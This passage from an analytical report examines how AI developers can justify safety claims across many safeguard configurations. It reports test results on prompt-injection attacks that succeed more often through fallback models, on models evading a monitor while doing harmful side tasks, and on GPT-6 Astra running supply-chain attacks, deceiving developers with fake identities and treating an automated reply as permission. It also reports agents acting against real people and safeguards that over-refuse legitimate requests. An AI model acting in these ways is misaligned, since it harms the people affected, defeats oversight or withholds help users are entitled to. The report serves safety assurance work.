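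A failed bounding case reveals little about the public deployment, as results that AISI published in December 2026 illustrate. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without a planned route for attackers. With safeguards disabled, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

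The network had no security staff to respond, and a mistake in its router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version has tighter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The tests are strong evidence that the unguarded models are dangerous. Whether the public can get the same help depends on the safeguards, which AISI had switched off.

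### Harmful actions that nobody asked for

Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, partly because of another inability claim, that its models are unlikely to be good at hiding harmful actions. In one test, Mythos 5.1 tried to complete a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. It succeeded in 22% of attempts when it couldn't reason before acting and in 13.9% when it could. Fable's extra classifiers are unlikely to make the model better at concealment, so this part of the argument carries over to Fable fairly well.

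Claims about how often a model misbehaves carry over less reliably. The fallback caused minor regressions in Anthropic's behavioural audit, which suggests Fable could be slightly worse than Mythos on some measures.

#### Hidden instructions and fallback

Anthropic found a larger possible effect in tests of prompt injection. In these attacks, someone hides an instruction in material an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The user means no harm, but the agent may follow the hidden instruction and leak private data.

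Anthropic recorded which model handled each attack on Fable 5.1. The figures below come from tests without the usual extra safeguards against prompt injection. The browser percentages are approximate because Anthropic published rounded fallback shares.

| Test | Success when Fable 5.1 answered | Success after fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 0 of 369 requests | 9.77% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 0 of 2,826 requests | All of the successful attacks |
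| Browser | About 1% | About 17% for Opus 4.8 and 2% for Opus 5 |
| Fixed set of attacks from public competitions | 0.07% | 0.06% |

The first three tests suggest that a cyber classifier can make an agent easier to hijack by sending its requests to an older model. In the test with the stronger coding attacker, about 64% of requests went to the fallback model, Opus 4.8, and 56.87% of all attacks succeeded. Every success came through Opus 4.8, so nearly nine in ten attacks on it must have worked.

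The comparison doesn't isolate the fallback's effect, because the classifiers decided which requests each model received. The hidden instructions that triggered the classifiers may also have been more dangerous. Gray Swan trained its coding attacker on earlier Claude models, and the browser attacks originally targeted Opus 4.7, which probably made Opus 4.8 an easier target than Fable. The fixed set of attacks, which Gray Swan chose because they worked on many models, showed no difference.

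An older fallback model may still be a disadvantage, since attackers have had longer to study it, but other safeguards can compensate. With Anthropic's strongest protection against prompt injection switched on, none of the browser attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded.

#### Conflicting results for GPT-6 Astra

Even without a fallback, test results can differ on how an unguarded model behaves. OpenAI gave its models very hard cyber tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. With safeguards unable to intervene, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did.

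AISI's simulations tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people install, and gave the opposite ranking. On September 28, 2026, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned activity of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. With cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

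Astra created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted that the reply was probably automated. A real supervisor might have refused, so the 29.2% depends partly on the simulation's replies. But Astra occasionally completed attacks even after AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed local systems.

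The two sets of tests may both be accurate, because they gave the models different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI designed its test in response to the Hugging Face incident, in which its agents broke into another company's systems during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI later revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. A developer that used only OpenAI's test would have a bounding result of zero, which AISI's simulation would contradict.

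AISI's figures aren't an estimate for the public deployment. OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour, so they probably lower the risk. Repeating the simulation with the classifiers on would show by how much. AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation, since a model may behave differently if it detects that it is in a simulation.

#### The danger of testing without safeguards

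Running the least-restricted variant can itself cause harm. In another evaluation, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 of these actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled. OpenAI said AISI had disabled the classifiers to measure the model's underlying capability and had allowed live internet access so that agents could download tools.

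Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, according to the prompt-injection section of its September card. This makes testing safer, but makes it harder for outsiders to check the least-restricted variant on which a dominance argument depends.

### Legitimate help that users don't get

Safeguards can also cause harm by withholding help. A defender may be unable to analyse an attack in progress, or a biologist may lose days of work. Blocking more requests generally makes this risk larger, so if *c*⋆ is the least-restricted variant and *w* is the hazard of withheld help,

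*R*<sub>w</sub>(*c*, *u*) ≥ *R*<sub>w</sub>(*c*⋆, *u*).

Testing *c*⋆ then gives a lower limit on the risk, but a safety claim needs an upper limit. For example, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's test when it ran without a system prompt or production classifiers, but Anthropic expects the model's production safeguards to interrupt users more often than Opus 5's do.

OpenAI reported the same combination for Astra. It found that in tests without system-level safeguards, the model was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests. But it warned that the deployed safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intends. They may stop defensive security work, long-running agents and even tasks that don't appear to involve cybersecurity.

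*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, an outside company that compares models, measured some of this effect by scoring Fable 5 twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The gap consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the test.

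This effect barely showed in the average across all subjects. Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because most of its tasks didn't trigger the classifiers. The average can therefore be acceptable even when scientists have a serious loss of service.

The evaluators were also testing more than one configuration under the name Fable 5. Through the developer interface, a flag produced a refusal unless the evaluator had enabled a fallback. In Anthropic's own products, Opus 4.8 answered automatically. Which configuration is worse depends on the hazard:

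| Hazard | Flagged request ends in a refusal | Opus 4.8 answers the flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker gets help | No help from that request | As much help as Opus 4.8 gives |
| The model takes harmful actions | No second model takes over | Opus 4.8 may behave worse than Fable |
| A legitimate user gets no help | Worse | Better, if Opus 4.8 can do the task |

Evaluators chose between these configurations according to what they wanted to measure. Artificial Analysis, another company that compares models, gave a single score that included the fallback answers, which made up about 8% of its tasks. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported them separately. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those in which Opus 4.8 took over. This difference doesn't show how much the switch itself affected the pass rate, because the tasks that triggered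 it may have been harder.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, recorded the switch between models in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs independent tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluation because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule, a safeguard against misuse, would have required it to hand over its private questions.

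## Repairing the argument: several worst cases, margins and tests of the order

A developer whose safeguards don't satisfy monotonicity can still avoid testing every configuration. It can test several bounding cases instead of one, add a margin for safeguards that might raise the risk, compare configurations directly, or choose safeguards designed so that they can't raise the risk. Software engineers, who face the same problem with much larger families, either test a sample of the configurations or build one safety argument that covers them all.

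### Several bounding cases

If a family has no single least-restricted member, the developer can test every member that no other member undercuts. Let *M* be the set of these members, so that nothing in the family is less restricted than any of them. Every configuration *c* outside *M* has a less restricted relative. If that relative is also outside *M*, it has a less restricted relative of its own. The family is finite, so this chain must end at a member of *M*, and monotonicity gives

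*R*ₕ(*c*, *u*) ≤ the largest *R*ₕ(*m*, *u*) for any *m* in *M*.

Of the three configurations that Anthropic described for customers in June, Fable 5 has all the safeguards of the other two. *M* therefore contains the two incomparable Mythos configurations, and two tests cover the family. Both Mythos configurations have the weights that customers use, so the developer doesn't have to assume that a helpful-only version represents them. But they still refuse some requests, which makes it harder to measure what the model could do.

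The members worth testing also depend on the hazard.

| Hazard | Bounding cases |
|---|---|
| An attacker gets help | The members with the fewest filters, with testers acting as determined members of the public |
| The model takes harmful actions | The member with no safeguards, and a member with each fallback model |
| A legitimate user gets no help | The member with the most safeguards |

Withheld help tends to increase with the number of safeguards, so a developer that tests for both this hazard and misuse ends up testing the configurations with the most and the fewest safeguards, much as a drug manufacturer tests the extremes in bracketing.

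The second row requires the developer to change the restriction order by treating "classifier with fallback" and "no classifier" as incomparable, instead of ranking the first as more restricted. Monotonicity then no longer includes the doubtful claim that a fallback never raises the risk, but the developer has to test at least one configuration with a fallback. The developer can do the same for any doubtful safeguard. Each pair left unranked makes monotonicity easier to defend but may add a test. If the developer ranks no pairs, *M* is the whole family and the developer has to test every configuration.

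The main drawback is the number of tests. With ten on/off safeguards, *M* can have up to 252 members for each hazard, although a real family would have far fewer. Every member of *M* must pass, so if each test has at most a 5% chance of passing a member that exceeds the limit, an unsafe family also has at most a 5% chance of passing, however many tests there are. But extra tests make a safe family more likely to fail. If each safe member has a 90% chance of passing, six independent tests all succeed only 53% of the time (0.9⁶), so the developer needs larger samples.

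This method still depends on monotonicity for the pairs that the developer does rank. It also covers only the hazards on the developer's list.

### A margin for safeguards that may raise the risk

Suppose switching on safeguard *i* can raise the risk by at most *d*ᵢ, whatever other safeguards are active. The developer can get from *c*⋆ to any configuration *c* by switching on its safeguards one at a time. Each step adds at most *d*ᵢ, so

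*R*ₕ(*c*, *u*) ≤ *R*ₕ(*c*⋆, *u*) + the sum of *d*ᵢ over the safeguards in *c*.

If every *d*ᵢ is zero, this is the ordinary dominance argument. Otherwise the developer has to show that *c*⋆ is below the limit by more than the sum.

For example, suppose *c*⋆ causes 2.0 incidents per 10,000 sessions and the limit is 3. A fallback can add at most 0.4 and a system prompt at most 0.2. The highest possible rate is then 2.0 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 2.6, so the developer can certify all four combinations after testing one.

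The bound does not count any reduction in risk from safeguards, and it gets weaker as the family grows. With ten safeguards that might each add 0.2, the margin is 2.0, so *c*⋆ would have to cause no more than 1.0 incident per 10,000 sessions for the family to pass. A developer might therefore have to reject a family in which every member is safe.

#### Why separate measurements aren't enough

The bound requires *d*ᵢ to hold whatever else is active. If a developer measures each safeguard alone, it learns only the safeguard's effect with everything else off. In the next table, both safeguards work as expected alone, but the system prompt makes the model use more technical language, which triggers the classifier more often. The fallback model causes 10 incidents per 10,000 sessions.

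| System prompt | Fallback | Share of sessions with fallback | Incidents per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 0% | 2.0 |
| On | Off | 0% | 2.2 |
| Off | On | 5% | 2.4 |
| On | On | 15% | 3.4 |

The last figure is 0.85 × 2.2 + 0.15 × 10 = 3.37. The fallback adds 0.4 without the prompt but 1.17 with it, so the family exceeds the limit even though the separate measurements suggested a maximum of 2.6.

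In Meng and colleagues' experiments on the smaller Gemma model, the privacy defence NPO raised the share of harmful answers about twice as much when used alone as when it followed DPO. On the larger Gemma, NPO lowered the share, so a margin measured on one model may be wrong for another.

To establish *d*ᵢ by measurement alone, a developer with ten safeguards would have to compare "on" with "off" in all 512 combinations of the other nine, which means testing the whole family. If safeguards interacted only in pairs, 56 configurations would be enough: one with everything off, ten with one safeguard on and 45 with two. But the developer would need evidence that larger groups don't interact.

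The design of a safeguard sometimes limits its effect. Suppose the software that routes requests never sends more than 5% of sessions to the fallback model and refuses any further flagged requests. If the fallback model causes at most 10 incidents per 10,000 of the sessions it receives, it adds at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 incidents per 10,000 sessions to the overall rate. Other safeguards can change which sessions the classifier flags, but they can't raise the 5% cap. The developer still has to show that the limit of 10 holds for any mix of flagged sessions. The developer also needs a separate cap for each customer if the safety claim covers customers individually.

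### Comparing configurations directly

A developer can test monotonicity by running the same tasks with a safeguard on and off, changing nothing else. Anthropic's comparison of Fable and Mythos didn't do this, because it changed two safeguards at once.

Let *p* be the incident rate with the safeguard off and *p*′ the rate with it on. The usual formula for the number of sessions in each arm of the experiment is

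*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*′(1 − *p*′)] / (*p*′ − *p*)².

The first constant limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% in a two-sided test. The second gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

| Rate with safeguard off | Rate with safeguard on | Sessions per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | About 23,500 |
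| 0.02% | 0.024% | About 2.2 million |

The last row uses the margin example, in which incidents rise from 2.0 to 2.4 per 10,000 sessions. Few developers could run as many realistic agent tasks as that row requires for a single safeguard. Direct comparison is therefore practical for common failures, or for tasks designed to provoke failures, but not for rare incidents in ordinary use.

Using the same tasks in both arms can reduce the number needed. Only tasks with different outcomes in the two arms provide information about which arm is worse. In the best case, every task that fails with the safeguard off also fails with it on, and the safeguard adds failures on another 1% of tasks. About 780 pairs are then enough to distinguish 1% from 2%. Pairing doesn't reduce the number needed if the outcomes in the two arms are unrelated.

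A developer can't treat a failure to find a difference as evidence that none exists. Anthropic's shortened behavioural audit had about 720 investigations per configuration. If a kind of incident never occurred in 720 independent sessions, its true rate could still be about 0.4%, because at that rate the chance of seeing none is (1 − 0.004)⁷²⁰, or about 6%. That rate is 40 incidents per 10,000 sessions, far above a limit of 3 per 10,000.

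The sessions may also not be independent. Suppose the 720 sessions consisted of 90 scenarios with eight runs each, and every run of a scenario had the same outcome. The developer would have only 90 independent observations, and the true rate could be as high as 3.3%.

A better experiment is one in which the developer chooses a tolerable increase in advance and tests whether a larger one can be ruled out. If the true rate is 1% in both arms, a one-sided 5% test with about 1,200 sessions per arm has an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of one percentage point or more. The result is an upper limit on the safeguard's effect in that one context, which the developer can use in a margin for configurations it has actually compared.

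The number of possible comparisons also limits this testing. With ten safeguards, there are 5,120 ways to switch a single one from off to on, because each has 512 combinations of the other nine. A developer would have to concentrate on the safeguards most likely to cause harm, such as fallbacks and changes to the weights, and on combinations that customers use. As with Llama-2, a search in one arm of a comparison can miss attacks that work there, so testers should try the best attacks from each arm in both.

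### Safeguards that can't raise the risk by design

Avoiding troublesome safeguards may be easier than measuring them. A fixed refusal that ends the exchange can't increase misuse, so a developer that uses one instead of a fallback model needs no margin for that hazard. However, users lose the answers the fallback model would have given.

A developer that wants to keep the fallback can require the fallback model to be at least as safe as the main model on the flagged requests, for the hazard in question.

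The rule can be hard to follow for several hazards at once. In Anthropic's browser tests, hidden instructions succeeded far less often against Opus 5 than against Opus 4.8, which favours Opus 5 as the fallback. But Opus 5 is also more capable, so it could give more help to an attacker who gets past its refusals, and an older model may be the better choice for limiting misuse. If no available model meets the rule for every hazard, the developer has to refuse the request or accept a margin.

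#### The non-degradation proof in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor*

One recent design for guardian models, which screen the requests that users send to a main model, comes with a proof that it doesn't degrade safety. In the usual design, a hard gate, the deployment returns a fixed refusal whenever the guardian labels a request harmful. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the refusal with advice to reduce unnecessary refusals. The guardian writes a short explanation of its concern, and the main model answers the request with this explanation added to its input.

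Let *R*<sub>gate</sub>(*x*) be the risk from request *x* with a hard gate and *R*<sub>adv</sub>(*x*) the risk with an advisor. Let β be an upper limit on the probability that the main model gives a harmful answer to a flagged request despite the advice. The central result is

*R*<sub>adv</sub>(*x*) ≤ *R*<sub>gate</sub>(*x*) + β × P(flag | *x*).

In the proof, the two designs are supposed to behave identically when the guardian raises no flag. When it raises one, the hard gate has zero risk and the advisor has a risk of at most β. If the developer forces the main model to produce the refusal, β is zero and the designs are equally safe. But the advisor then refuses every flagged request, just as a hard gate does, and no longer reduces unnecessary refusals.

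The proof compares the advisor with a hard gate, whereas a dominance argument needs a comparison with the unguarded model. A hard gate is at least as safe as the unguarded model in a single exchange, so the result implies

*R*<sub>adv</sub>(*x*) ≤ *R*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*x*) + β × P(flag | *x*).

This argument gives a margin rather than monotonicity, because adding advice could in principle raise the risk of a request from zero to β if the unguarded model always refuses it. If the guardian flags 5% of sessions and β is 1%, the margin is 5 incidents per 10,000 sessions, which exceeds a limit of 3 per 10,000.

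The whole argument therefore depends on β, for which Huang and colleagues report no measured value. They give two reasons to expect β to be small. The first is that more informative advice can't raise the error rate of a system that uses the advice optimally. This is true, but a language model may not use advice optimally.

Their other reason concerns how the model chooses tokens, the words or parts of words that it writes one at a time. The model gives every possible token a score. If the first token of a refusal scores κ higher than every alternative, the chance that the model picks something else is at most

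(*V* − 1)*e*<sup>−κ</sup>,

where *V* is the number of tokens in its vocabulary. The bound shrinks quickly as κ grows, but it starts high. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, κ = 10 gives a limit of 6.8, which is useless for a probability, and the developer needs κ of about 16.5 to get below 1%. Huang and colleagues argue that explanations typically increase κ but don't report its size.

They also suggest forcing only a key refusal token and letting the model write the rest freely. Their proof that β is then zero holds only if the rest of the refusal follows automatically from that token. A language model can begin with "I cannot" and still add practical detail, much as Fable 5.1 sometimes did without a system prompt.

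A developer could estimate β from a sample of *N* flagged requests. Huang and colleagues add a standard allowance for sampling error, √(ln(2/δ)/(2*N*)), where δ is the accepted chance that the limit on β is wrong. With *N* = 1,000, δ = 5% and no harmful answers in the sample, the limit is 4.3%. A sample average supports their bound only on average over similar requests, although they state that it holds for every request. As with classifiers, an attacker may find requests on which the advice always fails.

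The deployed design also differs from the one in the proof. The proof has two labels, safe and harmful, and assumes that the main model receives safe requests unchanged. In practice, the guardian also writes advice for requests it considers harmless but confusing or likely to invite a dishonest answer. If it mistakes a harmful request for one of these, the main model receives a note that the request is harmless. This might make a harmful answer more likely than with no guardian, and the proof doesn't cover this case. The trained guardian, GuardAdvisor, correctly handled only 86% of harmful test requests, so such a mistake is possible.

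The experiments don't settle whether advice increases harmful answers, because Huang and colleagues judged the advised answers only on robustness to noisy text, such as misspellings, and honesty about the model's limits. They mainly used GPT-4o-mini, and an automated judge compared its answers with and without advice.

| Source of the advice | Robustness: advised answer better | Robustness: original answer better | Honesty: advised answer better | Honesty: original answer better |
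|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardAdvisor | 63% | 34% | 69% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46% | 52% | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 59% | 54% | 44% |

GuardAdvisor's advice improved both measures, but GPT-4o's advice made the answers less robust, even though GPT-4o was slightly better at classifying requests (91.4% average accuracy, compared with 90.5% for GuardAdvisor). A guardian's accuracy therefore doesn't show that its advice is harmless, and a developer has to test the advised model for each hazard.

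### Sampling configurations

Software engineers often can't rank their configurations, because an optional feature may add a fault or hide one. Abal, Brabrand and Wąsowski illustrated this in *42 Variability Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2014) with a tiny program that sets *x* to 1 and later divides 2 by *x*. One optional feature adds 1 to *x* and another subtracts 1.

| Feature that adds 1 | Feature that subtracts 1 | Value of *x* | Result |
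|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 1 | Works |
| On | Off | 2 | Works |
| Off | On | 0 | Crashes |
| On | On | 1 | Works |

The program works with everything off and with everything on, so testing only those two extremes would miss the crash. Abal and colleagues found a real bug of this kind in the Linux kernel, where a hardware driver failed when one feature (TWL4030_CORE) was on and another (OF_IRQ) was off. They chose their 42 bugs for variety and drew no conclusions about how common each kind is.

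Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues (2016), in *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems*, provide some numbers. They collected 135 known faults from 24 open-source systems, including Linux, the Apache web server and the Firefox browser. Each fault appeared only in some configurations:

- 78 faults (58%) required one or more options to be on.
- 27 faults (20%) required one or more options to be off.
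- 30 faults (22%) required some options to be on and others off.

Testing only the configuration with everything off could have found the 27 faults in the second group but none of the others. Testing both extremes could also have found the 78 in the first group, for a total of 105 out of 135. These figures show that one extreme can be a poor guide to a family when nobody has established monotonicity. They don't predict how AI safeguards behave, because most software options add functions and many of the faults only stop a program from compiling.

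#### Which samples found the most faults

Medeiros and colleagues compared ten ways to choose a sample of configurations. One of them, pairwise sampling, includes every combination of settings for every pair of options. For ten on/off safeguards, six configurations are enough. One has every safeguard off. Among the other five, each safeguard is on in three configurations, and no two safeguards are on in the same three. This is possible because there are exactly ten ways to choose three configurations out of five. Any two of these sets of three overlap, so some configuration has both safeguards on. No two sets are the same, so each safeguard is also on in some configuration where the other is off.

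| Sample | Configurations for ten on/off safeguards | Faults found in the 24 software systems |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on, everything off | 2 | 78–80% |
| Each option on by itself | 10 | 78–80% |
| Each option off by itself | 10 | 78–80% |
| All pairs | 6 | More than 92% |
| The first three samples together | 22 | 133 of 135 |

Covering every combination of five options found all the faults but required many more configurations. About 83% of the faults involved only one or two options, which explains why small samples found so many of them. If AI safeguard failures followed the same pattern, 22 configurations out of 1,024 would reveal most problems, but there is no comparable collection of safeguard failures to check this against.

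The results were less favourable under realistic conditions. Some options exclude or require others; for example, a fallback requires a classifier to trigger it. Linux has 293,826 such constraints, and Medeiros and colleagues ran out of memory, even with 120 gigabytes, when they tried to cover every combination of three options. AI families have far fewer safeguards than Linux has options, so choosing a sample should be easy, but testing it takes more resources.

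Medeiros and colleagues counted a fault as found if the sample included a configuration in which it occurs, assuming that a suitable test would detect it. That assumption is reasonable for a compilation error, which occurs every time. But a configuration that causes an average of 3 incidents per 10,000 sessions has a 5% chance of producing none in 10,000 sessions. Running 10,000 sessions on each of 22 configurations takes 220,000 sessions for each hazard.

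Sampling also doesn't set an upper limit on the risk of untested configurations. It is most useful as a check on a dominance argument. If a sampled configuration is clearly worse than *c*⋆, then *c*⋆ isn't a valid bounding case. If none is worse, monotonicity becomes somewhat more credible.

### One safety argument for a whole product line

Car and truck manufacturers can offer hundreds of thousands of vehicle configurations and must show that each one is safe. Engineers call a family of related configurations a product line. Several research groups have tried to build one safety case for an entire line without ranking its members or choosing a worst case.

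#### Contracts between components

*Constructing Product-Line Safety Cases from Contract-Based Specifications* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2019) builds the safety case from the components. Each component has a contract that pairs an assumption about its surroundings with a guarantee that holds if the assumption is true. The paper's example is the fuel gauge in Scania trucks. A gauge that reads too high could let a truck run out of fuel in traffic, and the driver would then lose power steering. The safety requirement for the whole system is that the displayed fuel volume matches the actual volume within a tolerance.

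Engineers break this requirement down into contracts for smaller parts. They label each component and contract with the configurations in which it occurs. They then have to show three things:

1. Every basic component meets its contract.
2. Another guarantee, or an assumption about the larger system, supports each component's assumption, and the chain of support has no circles.
3. Each supporting statement logically implies the statement that depends on it.

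If all three hold, the whole system meets its requirement. The engineers test or verify the components instead of every truck they could assemble from them.

The theorem has its own monotonicity premise. Nešić and colleagues assume that composition is monotonic, which roughly means that combining components doesn't undo what each one guarantees. This can't be taken for granted for safety in general. Chechik (2025) describes safety as "notoriously non-compositional" in her keynote slides, *Assuring Product Lines of Complex Systems*. The contract method requires engineers to state which interactions they rely on, but it doesn't remove the problem of interactions.

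A contract for an AI filter could state that the filter stops 90% of harmful answers, assuming they are worded like those in its tests. If the developer then adds a system prompt that changes the model's wording, the developer no longer has evidence for that assumption and knows to test the filter again. Separate tests of the prompt and the filter might not have shown that a retest was needed.

#### Analysing every variant at once

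Murphy, Viger and colleagues (2024), in *PLACIDUS*, cover both the argument and the analyses behind it. They start with a method that works on one product, such as a program that checks a model of a device for unsafe states. They then "lift" it, which means redesigning it to work on the whole product line. Let *f* be the original analysis, *F* the lifted one and *X* the product line, and let *X*|*c* be the product with configuration *c*. The lifted analysis is correct if

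*F*(*X*)|*c* = *f*(*X*|*c*) for every valid configuration *c*.

Analysing the whole line and then looking up one product must give the same result as analysing that product directly. For certification, it is enough that a pass means every product passes, even if the tool reports only one failure when the line fails. A valid dominance argument gives the same guarantee, but it relies on a worst case, while PLACIDUS relies on the structure of the products.

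To guard against errors in the method, the researchers formalised it in Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs. They applied it to part of a safety case for a line of medical devices. One of their argument templates divides a set of situations into smaller groups and requires a proof that the groups cover the whole set. That requirement would catch the kind of omission Rushby warns about, such as an aircraft mode that nobody listed.

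#### Keeping the argument current

Safety cases also have to be updated when a system changes. Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik (2021), in *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases*, developed a method for finding which evidence a change affects, and in which variants. In their example, a car's lane-keeping system can have audio warnings, visual warnings or both. If an engineer changes the code for visual warnings, some evidence that applies to every car needs rechecking, but only for cars that have visual warnings. The researchers checked their method's correctness in Lean, because a tool that overlooked affected evidence could leave a hazard undetected.

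*Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy, Viger and colleagues, November 2025) added a similar analysis to the PLACIDUS approach. When engineers modify or add a feature, the analysis identifies which parts of the safety case may be out of date for which products. AI developers could use this analysis when they retune a classifier or change a fallback model, as Anthropic has done several times in this product line. Chechik points out that wireless updates further increase the number of configurations in cars, since some owners skip updates or install them late.

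#### What AI systems lack

These methods require a description of the product that engineers can divide by feature. In a description of a washing machine, an engineer can mark the heating step as part of the heating option, and deleting that step leaves an accurate description of a machine without the option. A language model has no such description. Refusal training changes weights that the model uses for every request, so nobody can mark some of them as "refusal" and delete them to get the model as it was before that training.

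Developers also lack proven component specifications. A guarantee such as "the model never explains how to make a known biological weapon" is easy to write, but no current method can prove it for all possible conversations. Tests support only a statistical guarantee for certain kinds of requests, but Nešić and colleagues' theorem requires logical implication. If several guarantees each hold only most of the time, the developer also needs to know whether they tend to fail together.

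The methods suit the ordinary software around the model better. A developer could specify and verify that every answer passes through the output filter, that a failed filter check results in a refusal, that only vetted accounts reach a configuration without cyber classifiers, and that the fallback share stays within a cap. Sankar and colleagues have already proved a guarantee of this kind, that their checker correctly applies a formal policy to tool calls. The developer would still need to test the model's own behaviour, but the proofs would rule out routing errors and silently disabled filters in every configuration that uses the verified software.
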